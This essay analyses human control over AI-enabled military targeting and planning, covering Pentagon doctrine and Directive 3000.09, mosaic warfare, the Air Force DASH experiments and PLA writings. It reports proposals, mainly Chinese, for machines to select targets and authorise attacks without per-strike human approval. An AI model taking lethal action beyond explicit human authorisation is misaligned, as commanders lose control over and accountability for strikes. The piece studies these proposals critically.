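Directive 3000.09 governs weapons, while targeting doctrine governs the staff work that leads to a strike, so guidance on software that finds and ranks targets fits more naturally in the doctrine. Bloomberg's Katrina Manson reported on 25 June 2026 that the Pentagon had approved a revised doctrine, *Joint Targeting*, in April. The Pentagon hasn't published it, so what outsiders know about its AI provisions comes from that reporting.

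The Pentagon is revising its military targeting doctrine, according to Bloomberg reporting based on internal documents and summarised on the news site La Nouvelle Tribune (Amoussou, 2026, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*). By this account, current procedures have a human operator initiate each action. The revised text envisages systems in which AI could start some steps of the process while a person supervises.

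The commander's role depends on which steps the software starts without being prompted. In the first section's example of a strike on a surface-to-air missile battery, software might detect a radar signal, turn a drone's camera towards it and start a collateral damage estimate. This would speed up preparation, but a component commander would still have to approve each strike. Alternatively, software might assign a weapon and begin the attack unless the commander stopped it, which would replace approval with a veto. Both arrangements fit the reported description, so the report alone can't show that the Pentagon has adopted the second.

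For now, the official replies favour the narrower reading. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not autonomously select and strike targets, and that military officials keep control of each engagement. A Joint Staff representative said the revision took several years of work and drew on lessons from operations and advances in AI. The Pentagon official was describing tools in use today, while the reported passage concerns systems the department might use later, so both can be true.

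The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) announced a revised Air Force targeting publication, released on 1 May. The revision incorporates recent changes to dynamic targeting and updates from the joint targeting publication, including 50 revised definitions. The newsletter doesn't identify the edition of the joint publication, though the timing fits the April revision. Its short summary of the Air Force revision mentions new requirements on civilian harm but not AI, even though the same issue mentions AI in connection with a different publication. This weakly suggests that the passage Bloomberg described concerns future practice and doesn't yet change how Air Force staff work. Alternatively, the Air Force may have used an older edition of the joint publication.

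Political leaders describe the human role in simpler terms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told senators that humans make the lethal decisions, and President Trump told Time magazine in April that he wouldn't allow AI to make them (Good Morning America, 2026). These are useful statements of intent, but they don't define what counts as a lethal decision. An officer who approves a strike on one launcher has clearly made one. A commander also makes one by releasing a drone to attack any launcher within a set area over two hours, but the drone selects which vehicle to destroy. Hegseth's statement could be accurate in both cases.

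Not all senior officers expect the present arrangement to last. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, according to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). He said people must first be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". That confidence comes from testing and limits set beforehand, which is much closer to the directive's approach than to a promise that a human will approve each strike.

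Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Schogol, a reporter at the military news site Task & Purpose, that America's adversaries are developing weapons that detect movement and fire automatically, while the US military isn't using AI to replace humans. That may be current American practice, but it isn't a legal or policy requirement, because Directive 3000.09 would allow an American service to propose such a weapon and submit it for senior review. The weapon might well fail that review, since a sensor that reacts only to movement can't tell a soldier from a child.

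### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of early December, the January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or completed an update without releasing it.

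Under the memorandum, the update must help the Pentagon adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit the administration's wider policy. That policy includes eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and two rounds of approval by three senior officials could easily look like such a barrier. But the policy also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. An update could keep the tests and shorten the approval process without contradicting either aim.

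The memorandum provides less guidance on where to put the human. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when necessary. That sounds like supervision, but the definition doesn't require the correction to come before the attack. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which keeps command with people but doesn't specify how closely they must examine a target. The phrase "human judgment" doesn't appear, and the only reference to human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. The Pentagon could keep, tighten or loosen its existing human-judgment rule and plausibly claim to have followed the memorandum.

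The memorandum is much more definite about suppliers. It requires the government to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. It also directs officials to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to limited waivers.

That section followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic that became public in February. Anthropic had insisted on some limits on the military's use of its technology, and Hegseth called its chief executive an "ideological lunatic" over the demand, according to a CNN story carried by KTVZ. The dispute was partly about autonomous weapons, and Just Security notes that the directive's definitions became part of it.

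The episode supports the reading of the directive given above. If American policy already required a person to approve every attack, a supplier's limit on autonomous weapons would have made little practical difference to the Pentagon. Its resistance suggests that it wanted to keep autonomous weapons as an option. Alternatively, the Pentagon may object to any company deciding what a military can do, whether or not the Pentagon plans to build the weapon in question. The memorandum makes this explanation more plausible. Both motives could have been at work, but neither would make sense if American policy had already ruled such weapons out.

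The Pentagon is meanwhile reorganising to use more of these systems. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Vincent (2026) described in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* as a way to combine and improve military drone operations. An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for firming up the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

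### What Congress could add

The human-judgment rule is Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. American law holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences, but according to the story KTVZ carried, it doesn't explicitly limit where in the kill chain they may use AI. If Congress set such limits by statute, a future defense secretary couldn't remove them by reissuing a directive.

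Congress is most likely to legislate controls on military AI through the annual defence bill. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* covers controls proposed in the House version for fiscal 2027. Clark, an expert quoted in the article, describes a shift from asking AI to find targets to asking it which weapons to use and how to assemble the kill chains. He argues that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, said that using AI in this way "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum".

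Clark's point is a good reason to regulate planning software as well as weapons. A final approver who sees one finished plan can't recover the objections that a lawyer, an intelligence analyst and a logistics officer would have raised while making it. Witnesses at a September hearing made a related argument, telling Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

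The controls are not yet law. The House and Senate have to agree on a single text, and in early December lawmakers were still weighing additions to the bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026). The effect of the controls will depend on their wording. A clause that only repeated "appropriate levels of human judgment" would prevent a new defense secretary from dropping the principle, but officers would still have to decide how much judgment each strike needs. Congress would have records to check if the law required commands to log how long reviewers spent on each target and what information they had.

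## Mosaic warfare: people command and machines control

Mosaic warfare is an American concept for fighting with many small, cheap units that a commander can recombine during a battle. A person decides what the force should achieve, and software works out which units should do it and how. The concept depends on the kind of planning software that Congress is considering regulating.

Mosaic warfare came from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for "Mosaic Warfare"* (2017) argues that stealth aircraft and precision weapons give the United States less of an advantage as other countries acquire comparable ones. It proposes linking cheaper systems in changing combinations, so that an enemy who destroyed some would still face the rest. Tom Burns, who ran the DARPA office responsible, coined the name with his deputy, Dan Patt. In *DARPA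 Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018), Burns compares existing weapons to puzzle pieces, each of which fits in only one place.

Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) turned the idea into a detailed command process in *Mosaic Warfare* and tested it in wargames. They wrote the study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, with DARPA sponsorship. It is a concept paper, not approved joint doctrine. They suggest the military might begin with an experimental force, and they list doctrine among the things the Pentagon would have to change.

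In one example, Clark and colleagues replace three destroyers with a frigate and several uncrewed vessels. A force built this way has far more units to coordinate, and they expect commanders and their staffs to struggle without automated help.

### From the commander's order to the machine's plan

The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The commander works out an overall approach and enters tasks into a computer, along with their priority, timing, location and acceptable risk. The commander also estimates the enemy's size and effectiveness.
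2. The software finds the units it can reach and keeps their number small enough for one person to manage. The commander chooses which of them it may use.
3. Those units "bid" for tasks by reporting their position, speed, condition and abilities. Clark and colleagues compare this to a ride-hailing app matching drivers with passengers.
4. The software simulates combinations of units and proposes one or more courses of action, each with tactics and movements for every task.
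5. The commander and any staff check the proposals against their strategy and their superiors' guidance, then pick one. If none fits, the commander changes the order and runs the software again.
6. Staff send out the orders, though the software might do so later on. Units carry them out and report when they finish or when something happens that the commander asked to hear about.

The software can also recombine units after an operation has started. So the commander approves a plan that may contain a dozen attacks, and machines may change how the force carries them out. This resembles setting limits in advance, with the plan as the limit, more than approving each strike. Directive 3000.09 would still cover any weapon in the plan that selected its own targets, but not the planning software.

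Clark and colleagues reserve the choice of task for a person. They contrast their software with a more general AI that would decide what needed doing, write its own orders and approve its own plan.

### Why command follows communications

Armed forces usually decide who commands whom and then build a network to support that arrangement. Clark and colleagues expect enemy jamming to break such networks, and they think the Pentagon may never be able to afford one that survives. They propose that commanders instead control whichever units they can reach, with software dividing a large force into cells accordingly. The software would keep closely related tasks under one commander, because two commanders who can't talk to each other may pursue conflicting priorities.

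A fairly junior officer could then end up commanding aircraft, boats and rocket launchers without a planning staff. Under ordinary mission command, this officer would improvise. Clark and colleagues worry that improvising would lead to poor decisions or habitual tactics that an enemy could predict, so they want software to do the staff's work. Hudson Institute's *DoD’s JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command* makes the same case for the Pentagon's project to link all the services' sensors and commanders. As the software improves, field commanders can act with more autonomy.

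That seems right, but the officer who most needs the software is also badly placed to check it, because they are inexperienced, short of staff and possibly out of contact with anyone senior.

Air power specialists have reached a similar view of local authority. The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) calls for command systems that "separate information from permission". Units would share information closely, but local commanders would decide for themselves except where the risk demanded tighter control. This would help commanders whose link to headquarters was slow or intermittent, but fewer senior people would see a plan before local forces carried it out.

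### What "optionality" means

Proponents call the main benefit optionality, meaning having more workable choices than the opponent. Acquisition Talk's *Optionality* (2021) quotes Bryan Clark, the CSBA study's lead author, as saying that optionality depends on force design and on command and control. Small units can combine in more ways, but finding those combinations takes a capable command system. According to the Hudson Institute's *JADC2 May Be Built to Fight the Wrong War*, American commanders with more options would be more likely to choose well and quickly, while Chinese commanders would have to prepare for more possible attacks.

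Clark and colleagues measured this by counting the combinations of sensor, command post and weapon available in a force, then taking the natural logarithm. If every sensor can work with every command post and every weapon, the score is:

complexity = ln (sensors × command posts × weapons)

Three ships that each use only their own sensor, command post and weapon offer three combinations, for a score of 1.1. If the ships can share all nine components freely, they offer 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, for a score of 3.3. The score counts every combination equally, including ones that no reasonable commander would use.

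### A commander with seven units

Suppose a commander aboard a frigate has to get a convoy past a headland before dawn. An enemy radar there guides anti-ship missiles. The commander has the frigate, two camera drones, a jamming drone, two uncrewed missile boats and a rocket launcher ashore. The commander orders the software to plan the radar's destruction by 4 a.m. without risking the crew.

Enemy jamming has cut the link to the rocket launcher, so the software leaves it to an officer ashore who can still reach it. The commander holds the frigate back. Any plan now needs at least one camera drone and at least one boat, with the jamming drone optional. There are three ways to choose the camera drones, three ways to choose the boats and two choices about the jammer, which makes 18 combinations before anyone considers routes or timing. The software shows three of them (the percentages are invented):

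| Plan | Units used | Estimated chance of success | Kept in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both camera drones, jammer, both boats | 90% | Nothing |
| B | One camera drone, jammer, one boat | 75% | One camera drone, one boat |
| C | Both camera drones, both boats | 80% | Jammer |

The commander picks plan B to keep something in reserve. The enemy shoots down the camera drone on its way in, and the software sends the other one without a new approval. If the commander allowed substitutions, the original approval covers the replacement.

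The software left fifteen combinations off the screen, and most of them were probably worse. It also didn't offer the option of jamming the radar for two hours while the convoy went past, because the order was to destroy the radar. A commander who thinks of jamming can rewrite the order. But if the software dropped a better plan because its records wrongly showed one boat as low on fuel, the three plans on the screen would still look sensible, and the commander would have no particular reason to look for a fourth.

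### The CSBA wargames

Clark and colleagues tested their concept in three wargames set around 2035. The scenarios were an evacuation from the Democratic Republic of Congo, a confrontation with a regional power attacking American allies, and an attack on a network of radars and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya.

In each game, a traditional team planned by hand, using forces projected from the Pentagon's existing plans. A mosaic team had a command cell and three planning cells. The planning cells used a simplified version of the control software, which offered three courses of action at a time. The two teams had forces of roughly equal capability. Nobody played the enemy. The organisers followed a script, which they could adjust, and a computer model calculated the results.

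| Claim | What the organisers looked at | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders can trust the software | Players' willingness to accept its plans | Players quickly accepted most of them | Players did little analysis and couldn't write their own plans |
| The force will confuse the enemy | Complexity score | Much higher for mosaic forces | No live enemy to confuse |
| Commanders can do more at once | Separate actions per turn | More for the mosaic team, but the gap narrowed in the third game | The mosaic team had more people |
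| Decisions will be faster | Time taken to issue orders | Shorter and more consistent for the mosaic cells | The traditional team had no comparable planning tool |
| Commanders can carry out their strategy better | Objectives and losses in the third game | Only the mosaic team achieved its objectives | The organisers assumed that the technology worked |

In the third game, the mosaic force lost more units than the traditional force, but its losses cost less than a third as much. That is a good argument for cheap uncrewed units, but it has little to do with who writes the plan. Because the mosaic team had both a different force and a different command process, the games can't show how much each contributed to the results.

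In the third game, returning players on the traditional team assumed that crewed units would work out more of the tactics themselves, and the team came closer to matching the mosaic side's number of actions. This suggests that ordinary mission command recovered some of the advantage without any AI. But as losses mounted, the traditional team went back to detailed planning, and its fifth turn took so long that it had no time to plan a sixth.

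The finding on trust is the weakest. Players tended to accept the software's plans "without significant question or analysis", which Clark and colleagues attribute to the simplified software. Players who rejected a plan had to change their orders and run the software again. The organisers meant this rule to stop players falling back on familiar tactics, but it also removed the most obvious way to challenge the machine. Players focused closely on a single score attached to each plan, even though it wasn't a true measure of the force's capability. Some asked how an unfamiliar plan would work, but they couldn't get an explanation from the software.

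DARPA sponsored the study and one of the concept's inventors co-wrote it, so its favourable results deserve some caution. Clark and colleagues are candid about most of these problems, though, and describe the benefits as largely theoretical before presenting the games. The games are best read as showing how mosaic warfare would work if somebody solved its problems with logistics, communications, AI and autonomy.

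### The Air Force tries real software

The US Air Force has since tested working planning tools in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). According to Executive Gov, crews in the first experiment, in 2025, ran a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with prototypes. The Air Force reported that crews planned seven times faster with the prototypes and made no more mistakes than with their existing tools. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the crews used the prototypes second, but practice alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

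The next two experiments produced more detailed figures:

| | DASH 2 (July 2025) | DASH 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Plan wider operations, such as an airstrike or the protection of a disabled ship |
| People without AI | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans viable |
| Software | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute, with 97% of the best tool's plans viable |
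| Reported errors | Subtle mistakes, such as the wrong sensor for the weather | No hallucinations (fabricated or irrelevant outputs) observed |

Major General Robert Claude gave the DASH 2 timings to reporters, as covered in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). By those timings, the software produced each plan about 400 times faster than people did. Claude said that some of its plans weren't viable and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. Henley reports in the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools, so some easily fixed mistakes were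 to be expected.

Another DASH 2 result, the number of solutions generated, matters more for command. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to review the solutions to a single problem. Software that generates options this quickly must also discard nearly all of them before anyone sees them.

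The software achieved its most impressive result in DASH 3. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports the 97% and 48% figures, which compare the best machine with typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, qualified the result in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). He said the organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the operators under stress, and that one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. He added that the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data beforehand so that its software could process it, and that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

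TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* covered earlier tests in the series, so the lack of observed hallucinations in DASH 3 was an improvement. But the DASH 3 simulation couldn't fully represent weather, and people inserted effects such as airfield closures by hand. This made the experiment a poor test of whether developers had fixed the kind of weather mistake Claude described.

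Even with these cautions, DASH 3 is decent evidence that software can draft better plans than ordinary operators who face an unfamiliar problem and a short deadline. A junior mosaic commander would use it under the same conditions. The results are more than a year old, so such tools may well be better now.

### AI agents on the staff

The experiments continued in 2026 with more ambitious tools. Tasks in July included automatically recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a Space Force officer leading a crew alongside Air Force battle managers. Workload data supported the view that operators in both services struggle with similar information overload. DefenseScoop's *Air Force,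 Space Force combine multiple AI tools* covers a related wargame that combined several tools. Colonel Teina Stallings-Lilly says in the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the department is moving beyond simple decision support.

American writers increasingly propose AI agents for this work. An agent pursues a goal through many steps, whereas most planning tools answer one request at a time. An article in *Small Wars Journal* dismisses many current military AI products as retrieval and summary tools, and argues for agents that continuously combine sensor data, operations and feedback on results. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) proposes a more modest staff role, in which AI would condense field reports for commanders and turn their guidance into concise instructions for units. Chinese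 researchers are also exploring AI staff officers.

These are proposals, and the rules for using such agents are less developed than the proposals themselves. Tucker (*Will airmen trust AI?*, 2026) reports that making Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions.

Agents would greatly enlarge the share of planning that a commander never sees. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan, and developers could build software for the other 12. If each step were right 97% of the time and nobody caught any mistakes, only about 67% of finished plans would be free of error (0.97^13). This is only an illustration, because real steps aren't equally reliable and later ones may correct earlier mistakes. But it suggests that a 97% score on one step doesn't justify letting software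 run all 13 unchecked.

Condensed reports create a similar problem earlier in the process. The commander could be using a summary written by software to choose from a list also written by software, and both might leave out an important detail.

### What the commander can't see

Proponents argue that a commander who sets the task and picks the plan remains in command. That is formally true, but the choice involves real judgement only if the commander can also judge what the software left out. Slides that NDIA, an American defence industry association, presented on mosaic-style operations call for a command system that assesses the "entire option space". Software might manage that, but the commander would still see only a handful of plans, and the person or software that chose them would have made much of the decision.

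Human staffs have always given commanders a short list of courses of action and dropped others, sometimes for bad reasons. But a commander can ask the staff what they rejected, an officer who disagreed may speak up unprompted, and staff members check one another's work. A single program provides none of these safeguards unless its designers build in a substitute.

Clark and colleagues address this problem with explanations. They admit that users can't easily trace a machine-learning model's predictions back to its data, and they call explanations essential. Wargame players wanted to know what communications a plan required, how its units would manoeuvre and what each unit contributed. That information would help, but it only covers the plan shown, so a commander could have all of it and still not know why the machine hadn't offered a different one.

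Experimenting with the software is a better check. In the wargames, players could change their estimate of the enemy, their priorities or their preference for crewed units, and see how the proposals changed. If a small change in the enemy's estimated strength reversed the recommendation, the commander would know to be careful. Clark and colleagues concede that repeated runs use up some of the time the software saves. That looks like a good use of the time, since on the DASH 3 figures a commander could run the software ten times and still have about nine minutes left to think before a human crew had finished its plans.

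Clark and colleagues expect commanders to scrutinise the software's recommendations closely at first, then accept them more readily as it builds a good record. This is reasonable for routine tasks, but much less so against an enemy who studies the software and looks for situations where its record no longer applies.

Editing offers some protection, because an officer who has to finish a plan is more likely to find its gaps than one who only selects it. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a DASH 3 participant, called some of the software's outputs "about 80% solutions" and treated them as a starting point. But the operators scored only 48% on their own plans, so they may not be reliable judges of a machine's, though recognising a bad plan is often easier than writing a good one. The Air Force's accounts of DASH 2 and DASH 3 include no figure for how many bad plans the operators caught.

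A War on the Rocks article objects more broadly that the Pentagon has mostly modernised control, especially the tools for striking targets quickly, rather than command. The convoy commander's software, for example, was very good at working out how to destroy the radar, but the commander needed somebody to ask whether destroying it was necessary.

A further objection is that mosaic warfare could cause escalation, because it tries to confuse the enemy. Clark and colleagues accept that foreign leaders might mistake a complex, uncertain deployment for preparations to attack, or for weakness, and strike first. They would therefore keep traditional ships and formations among the forces that face an adversary in peacetime. They also argue, reasonably, that sending a large carrier group can escalate a confrontation. Their wargames can't resolve the objection, because the organisers chose conflicts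 that were unlikely to escalate and used a scripted enemy. The organisers also didn't explore what might happen if both sides had automated forces.

The Air Force could test the option-list problem fairly cheaply in a future DASH. Organisers could secretly remove the best plan from some of the lists and record how often commanders noticed the omission. One group could choose only from the list, another could edit the plans, and a third could sketch its own plan before seeing the machine's. If the third group did much better, giving commanders a few minutes to sketch a plan first might help more than generating another 6,000 options.

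## Chinese military writings on intelligentized warfare

Chinese officers study mosaic warfare, and in their own writings they also consider what a commander still does once software can sense, predict and plan. Most say that the commander decides, but most would also give people only limited control over machines during the fighting itself. "The commander decides" therefore often means that a person sets the task rather than approving the strike.

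China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) doesn't publish the operational regulations that might show where it places humans in machine-speed decision loops. Bresnick (2024) reports in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that, as of 2024, the PLA had also released no official guidance on intelligentized warfare, and he thinks it keeps the definition vague on purpose. Outsiders have to work from speeches, textbooks, newspaper articles and procurement documents.

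### What outsiders can read

Official statements are the most authoritative sources but give the least detail. In October 2017 Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and the military, told a Party congress that the PLA should speed up "military intelligentization". In its 2019 defence white paper, the government added that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon". Such statements set a direction but do not specify who approves an attack.

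The Academy of Military Science, the PLA's top research institute for military theory, published an edition of the textbook *The Science of Military Strategy* in 2013, and the National Defense University published its own in 2020. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, calls the 2020 book a decisive turn in doctrine because it makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. "Doctrine" may be too strong a word, since a textbook doesn't bind a unit as a regulation would. But the university trains the PLA's most senior commanders, so the book is good evidence of what they learn.

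Most of the detail comes from PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that runs the armed forces. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the American research organisation CNA, analysed 52 articles from October 2017 to December 2020. PLA Daily published 69% of them, and writers from the Academy of Military Science wrote more than a quarter. The study warns that such articles may not represent official policy. *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) gives the newspaper more weight, because nothing appears in it without institutional approval.

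PLA Daily's editors have approved a prediction that AI will take people out of the decision loop, and also many assurances that it won't. Positions the newspaper repeats over the years are therefore better evidence of PLA thinking than any single article.

An article's weight also depends on who wrote it. Rong and Hu's *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* discusses artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most mental tasks. Both writers work at the National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. People with influence over training are evidently thinking about very capable AI, but their article is not official doctrine.

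### The stage after informatization

The PLA describes its modernisation as three overlapping stages. Mechanization (机械化) replaced human strength with tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization (信息化) connected those machines through networks, so that victory depended on collecting information and denying it to the enemy. Intelligentization (智能化) uses AI to do some of the thinking. For Pollpeter and Kerrigan, the difference between the last two stages is that informatized systems assist people, while intelligentized systems take over functions that people used to perform.

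Chinese authors disagree about how sharply intelligentized warfare breaks with earlier warfare. In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Iida writes that one group at the PLA's National Defense University compares AI with gunpowder and the steam engine. Two authors from the PLA's infantry college call intelligentized warfare merely the highest form of informatized warfare. Iida attributes the disagreement partly to different forecasts about AI. Writers who expect it to match or surpass human intelligence fairly soon foresee a new kind of war, while those who expect it to remain an aid foresee a continuation of informatized warfare.

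This disagreement affects more than terminology because the same forecast shapes a writer's view of command. A writer who expects AI to remain a tool has little reason to plan for commanders to hand over decisions.

The PLA also has a more immediate use for AI in mind. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that the PLA's "core operational concept", multi-domain precision warfare, uses AI to find and strike weak points in an enemy's network of sensors, command posts and communications. An enemy can move or repair many of those weak points, so the PLA has the same incentive to act quickly as American planners.

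### From the sensor to the commander's order

Chinese writers agree that people and machines will make decisions together, but they have no fixed term for this. Iida lists 人机共同决策 ("human-machine joint decision making"), 人机混合决定 ("human-machine mixed decisions") and 人机共同决定 ("human-machine joint decisions"), and takes this variety as a sign that the writers don't agree on what role each should have.

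Suppose a Chinese force has landed on a beach and its commander expects a counterattack. This example illustrates the usual division of labour between commander and machine. The landing and its numbers are invented, but the machine's tasks come from *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025). Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, reviewed the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023.

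1. **Sense.** Software combines satellite images, radar tracks, drone video and posts from the internet, and reports an armoured column 30 km inland.
2. **Predict.** It estimates that the column will arrive in 50 minutes, and how likely each of the commander's options is to stop it.
3. **Plan.** It drafts plans for reconnaissance and fire, and suggests changes to any option that looks risky or ineffective.
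4. **Decide.** The commander accepts, changes or rejects a plan, and answers for the result.
5. **Adjust.** As the fight develops, the software tracks each unit's condition and recommends moving some of them. The commander agrees or doesn't.

An American officer who had used the Air Force's DASH prototypes would recognise nearly all of this, but some PLA authors want to join the commander to the machine unusually closely. Xu Chunlei and two colleagues, whom Iida cites, describe today's command systems as external tools of the human brain and expect future ones to act as an extension of it, in a fused "command brain" (指挥大脑). Another author, Dong Jianmin, wants software to prompt commanders to decide as soon as its analysis is ready, because a commander working alone would decide too late for the decision to be useful. The commander would still make the choice, but the software would strongly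 influence its timing.

The clearest allocation of authority comes from Yuan Yun and two co-authors at the Academy of Military Science, who published it in PLA Daily in April 2019. Iida summarises it by level of war:

| Level | Decisions | Who makes them |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Selecting targets and permitting attacks, in air defence, missile defence and network defence, for example | The machine, except where the case is politically sensitive, the objective is special or the environment is complex |
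| Campaign | Planning operations, assigning tasks, selecting targets, allocating resources | People, who can hand over part of the work |
| Strategic | Personnel, when to start and stop fighting, weapons that could kill very large numbers of people | People, with AI in a supporting role |

Yuan and colleagues' proposal is far more permissive than a slogan about human command would suggest. They would let the machine authorize attacks at the tactical level because human reactions are too slow, whereas per-strike approval reserves that decision for a person. The proposal is unremarkable for missile defence, where Western crews already rely on automatic engagement when time is short, but its principle isn't obviously limited to that use.

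Read literally, the exceptions would return a large share of tactical decisions to people in a war over Taiwan, the war the PLA is most likely to fight. Almost any operation there would be politically sensitive, and most would take place among civilian ships and aircraft. But when a machine selects targets in seconds, nobody has time to judge whether each one is sensitive. People would have to set limits in advance by marking out sensitive areas and target types.

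Some of the 2023 articles that Takagi reviewed, however, treat the division of labour as temporary and describe three phases. At first, a commander studying a mission asks a language model about similar past battles. Later, the model writes the entire operational plan from the commander's guidance. In the last phase, AI runs the process from planning through combat and dominates battlefield decisions. In the invented beach example, this last phase would remove the fourth step or reduce it to a formality.

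Their case that AI will get that far is weak in places. One argument is that a model outscored 90% of candidates in the American bar exam, so it might surpass most commanders too. But an exam has set answers and no opponent. The argument from AlphaZero is better. That program became stronger at Go than its predecessor by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and some PLA authors infer that AI could likewise learn to fight without learning from human wars. But Go has fixed rules, so a computer can simulate it perfectly. An AI that practised millions of landings in a simulator would learn to win there, but nobody could be sure how much of what it learned would apply to a real landing.

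### Can a commander keep up?

A minority of the writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey expect machines to replace people completely as combat becomes too fast and complicated for humans. In one article, people stay in the chain of command but face changes that "the human brain can no longer quickly accommodate and efficiently process". Li Minghai of the National Defense University expects the roles to reverse, with people assisting machines that make the decisions. Some writers predict that automated systems will cut decision times from seconds to milliseconds or even nanoseconds.

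If they're right, people have to decide earlier. Several authors describe how this would work. In one version, people choose targets, deploy forces, assign missions and define success, and AI-enabled weapons then carry out the reconnaissance, strikes and damage assessment. In another, people build the weapons, plan the operation and devise the tactics, but may take no direct part in the fighting. In both versions people set limits in advance, but how much they know about what the machine will hit differs greatly.

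Most writers in the survey reject fully replacing people with machines, for three main reasons. Machines need people to design, build and manage them. War is a conflict between people, so winning it means influencing people. Machines also lack human creativity and flexibility. Some writers add the Marxist and Maoist principle that people, not weapons, are the decisive factor in war.

These arguments support less than the writers seem to think. A drone needs designers whether or not anybody supervises its attacks, and a government can influence its enemy with strikes that no officer approved individually. Creativity matters for command, but much more in planning a campaign than in shooting down a missile. Even the Maoist principle is compatible with nearly any arrangement, since a person who designs the force and plans the war can claim to be decisive. A writer can therefore accept all of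 these points and still let the machine fire, which helps explain why so many promise human command but ask for so little control over tactical machines.

A minority of writers favor stricter limits on machine autonomy. One author in the survey wants commanders at all levels to make decisions personally and issue the combat orders, and thinks total machine autonomy would be a disaster for humanity. Even this author accepts that autonomous systems might eventually work without human control once a person has decided when and how to use them.

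The best-known recent defence of human command appeared in PLA Daily on 31 December 2024. Its author argued that AI lacks self-awareness and "must remain a tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). The author also argued that commanders can respond to changing situations and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, whereas AI works within the limits of its algorithms.

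The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) reports that the Chinese article recommended a model in which humans plan and AI carries out commanders' tactics under some human oversight. The article is clear that humans do the planning, but it leaves open whether a human must authorise each attack. Its description would fit a force in which an officer approves every shot, but also a swarm that picks its own targets while somebody watches a screen.

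Lim's figures cover more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number explicitly giving a human commander the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share giving a commander the final say rose from about 5% to 6%. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled. Statements of human control therefore grew only slightly faster than coverage of the subject, which suggests a settled position more than a hardening one.

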